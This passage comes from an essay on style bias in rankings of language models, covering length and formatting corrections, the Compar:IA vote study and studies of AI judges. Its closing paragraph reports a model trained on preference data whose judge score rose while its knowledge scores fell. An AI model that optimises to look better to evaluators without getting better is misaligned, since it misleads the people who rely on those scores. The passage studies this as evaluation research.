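The regression has the same problem in a simpler form. Let $s$ be a text's style, such as its length, and suppose that style contributes $a\,s$ to its real quality. Voters also give it a bonus of $b\,s$ that it doesn't deserve. The votes then depend on

$$u+a\,s+b\,s=u+(a+b)\,s,$$

where $u$ is the part of quality unrelated to style. A regression can estimate the sum $a+b$, and that is what $\gamma$ measures. It can't divide the sum, because every division predicts the same votes. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of the sum more precise and leaves the division as uncertain as before.

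The correction removes all of $(a+b)\,s$, when it should remove only the bias, $b\,s$. In the invented example with 100 comparisons, A's texts are usually longer, and the correction puts B ahead. That is right if voters just like long texts. But if longer texts are better because they make more points, A is the better author and the uncorrected ranking was right. The two authors tie if about 56% of the length coefficient is bias, and we can't tell from the 100 outcomes whether the actual share is higher or lower.

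In a realistic example from LMSYS, a chatbot that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. When the site, now called Arena, later added a control for sentiment, it similarly warned that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

For a dataset like LMCA, where the strongest critiques come largely from a few experts who write at length, a length correction would take credit away from those experts. Some of that credit might be undeserved, but we can't tell from the ratings how much.

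### The French Compar:IA arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined this problem on a larger scale, using 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, much like Chatbot Arena. The study used only votes with a clear winner and measured each answer as it stood when the person voted.

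The style-corrected Bradley-Terry model first included five kinds of formatting, then also length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. With formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. On the slightly smaller set of votes with all measurements, adding the other features reduced this figure from 20% to 11%. The coefficient for bold therefore depends heavily on which other features the model includes.

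The choice of features also changes the ranking. Correcting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. Correcting for the full set moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The corrected and uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.93, so the ratings changed less than these moves suggest. Many models must have similar ratings, so a small change can move one past many others. The model using all the features classified 64.2% of the votes correctly, compared with 63.5% for the one using formatting alone.

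One of the strongest predictors was vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. Whether this should count as style is debatable, because an answer that covers more ground or uses the right technical terms will also have a more varied vocabulary.

Zilinskas and colleagues then made three descriptive checks to see whether the votes could distinguish bias from quality:

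| Check | Result | If formatting sways voters | If better models format more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do highly rated models use more formatting? | Yes, correlation 0.60 (0.46 after correction) | Formatting raised their ratings | Their answers are better and also better organised |
| Does bold matter equally among weak and strong models? | No, 20% higher odds in the bottom tier, 12% in the middle, 14% in the top | Voters rely on looks when the content is poor | Structure separates the better answers among weak models |
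| Do models that format heavily lose most from the correction? | Yes, correlation −0.98 | The correction removed their unfair advantage | The correction removed part of their quality |

All three results fit both explanations. The last result was almost guaranteed, because subtracting points for formatting lowers the ratings of the models that use it most. The checks can't distinguish between the two explanations because the ratings, tiers, and coefficients all come from the same votes.

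In the formatting-only model, bold was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange and 7% higher odds when they voted after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a chatbot. But this evidence has the same weakness, because people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or already received better answers.

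### Evidence from outside the votes

If formatting were only a bias, correcting for it should bring the ranking closer to benchmarks that measure ability without votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had 38 models in common with the rankings. Its rank correlation was 0.72 with the uncorrected ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every difference was within the margin of error.

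This is mild evidence against treating formatting as pure bias, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Most of the benchmarks had fewer than 20 matching models, and they test things like science and programming, while visitors to the site may want help with a letter. The 38 models compared also don't include some of the most interesting cases. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

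A randomised experiment would measure the effect of formatting more directly. The site could show the same answer with bold text and headings to some voters and without them to others, so any difference in votes would be due to formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this experiment. It could also test their prediction that, if formatting works by helping people find the main points, it should matter more after one exchange than after several.

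Length is harder to randomise, because adding words usually adds information. A benchmark builder could instead use texts with a known difference in quality. For example, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji made deliberately flawed answers and tested how crowd workers, experts and language models rated them. An expert could rate plain-text versions of a set of critiques, all of equal length, and the builder could then check whether the style coefficient shrinks.

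Until such evidence exists, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings together. Comparing the two shows how much a model's position depends on the correction for style, which is useful to know even when neither ranking is clearly right.

### Does style change the ranking of models?

Two studies of language models as judges seem to conflict. In one, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), judges compared chatbot answers overall and on five criteria: completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score across chatbots was 0.999 for style and 0.88 for correctness.

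A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. A judge that has already formed an overall preference may repeat it when asked about style, so the correlation doesn't show that style led to the preference.

The researchers' second experiment is better evidence because they altered one chatbot's answers in several ways and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
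| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge was evidently far more sensitive to tone than to a false statement. But the changes weren't equally large, since the sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model from 2024 that may not have learned some of the facts.

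Feuer and colleagues also found that a language-model judge's ranking of eight top models correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known answers. Without showing the judge those answers, they gave it pairs of responses and asked it to pick the one it was more confident was correct. They ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, then compared the ranking with the models' actual accuracy. On four of the benchmarks, the rank correlation was above 0.9, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge could answer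 only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself, and when it graded each response separately, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order.

Correcting for length and formatting barely changed these rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both responses were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't determine the winner. Part of the explanation is that some superficial cues correlate with accuracy. Weaker models often repeated themselves instead of stopping after their final answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding such repetition to one response lowered its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right.

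### When errors on single pairs average out

Both results can hold because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of answers. In an invented example, model A is right on 70% of questions and model B on 60%, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is right on 46% of questions, and the judge picks the correct answer on 80% of those. On the other 54%, both are right or both are wrong, so the judge can only choose by style.

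| Style on the 54% of questions where correctness can't decide | Share of all comparisons A wins |
|---|---|
| Each model has the more attractive style equally often | 53.0% |
| B always has it, and wins 60% of these pairs | 47.6% |
| A always has it, and wins 60% of these pairs | 58.4% |

In the first row, style may decide more than half of the individual comparisons, but it helps both models equally. With 1,000 questions, A ranks higher about 97% of the time. In the second row, B ranks higher, and adding questions makes this wrong ranking more certain. The third row resembles Remeli and Hardt's finding on repetition, where a superficial cue helps the more accurate model.

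Style therefore distorts a ranking when it differs consistently between models in ways that don't match their ability. This is more likely among models of similar ability. Many of the chatbots that Feuer and colleagues tested were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different further training, so they could differ a lot in style while having similar knowledge. Remeli and Hardt compared models from very small ones to Claude Opus 4, and dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Large differences in ability are easier to detect despite a style bias. They also asked their judge which response was correct, a narrower question than which was better.

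This averaging doesn't help a judge choose between two individual critiques. The judge could rank a group of authors correctly and still be wrong about many of their texts, and a pairwise benchmark counts each of those errors.

Averaging also fails when someone trains a model to win the comparisons, because training can push all its answers towards the style the judge rates highly. Remeli and Hardt didn't test this. Feuer and colleagues give one example, a Llama model they trained further on preference data. Its score from the language-model judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.
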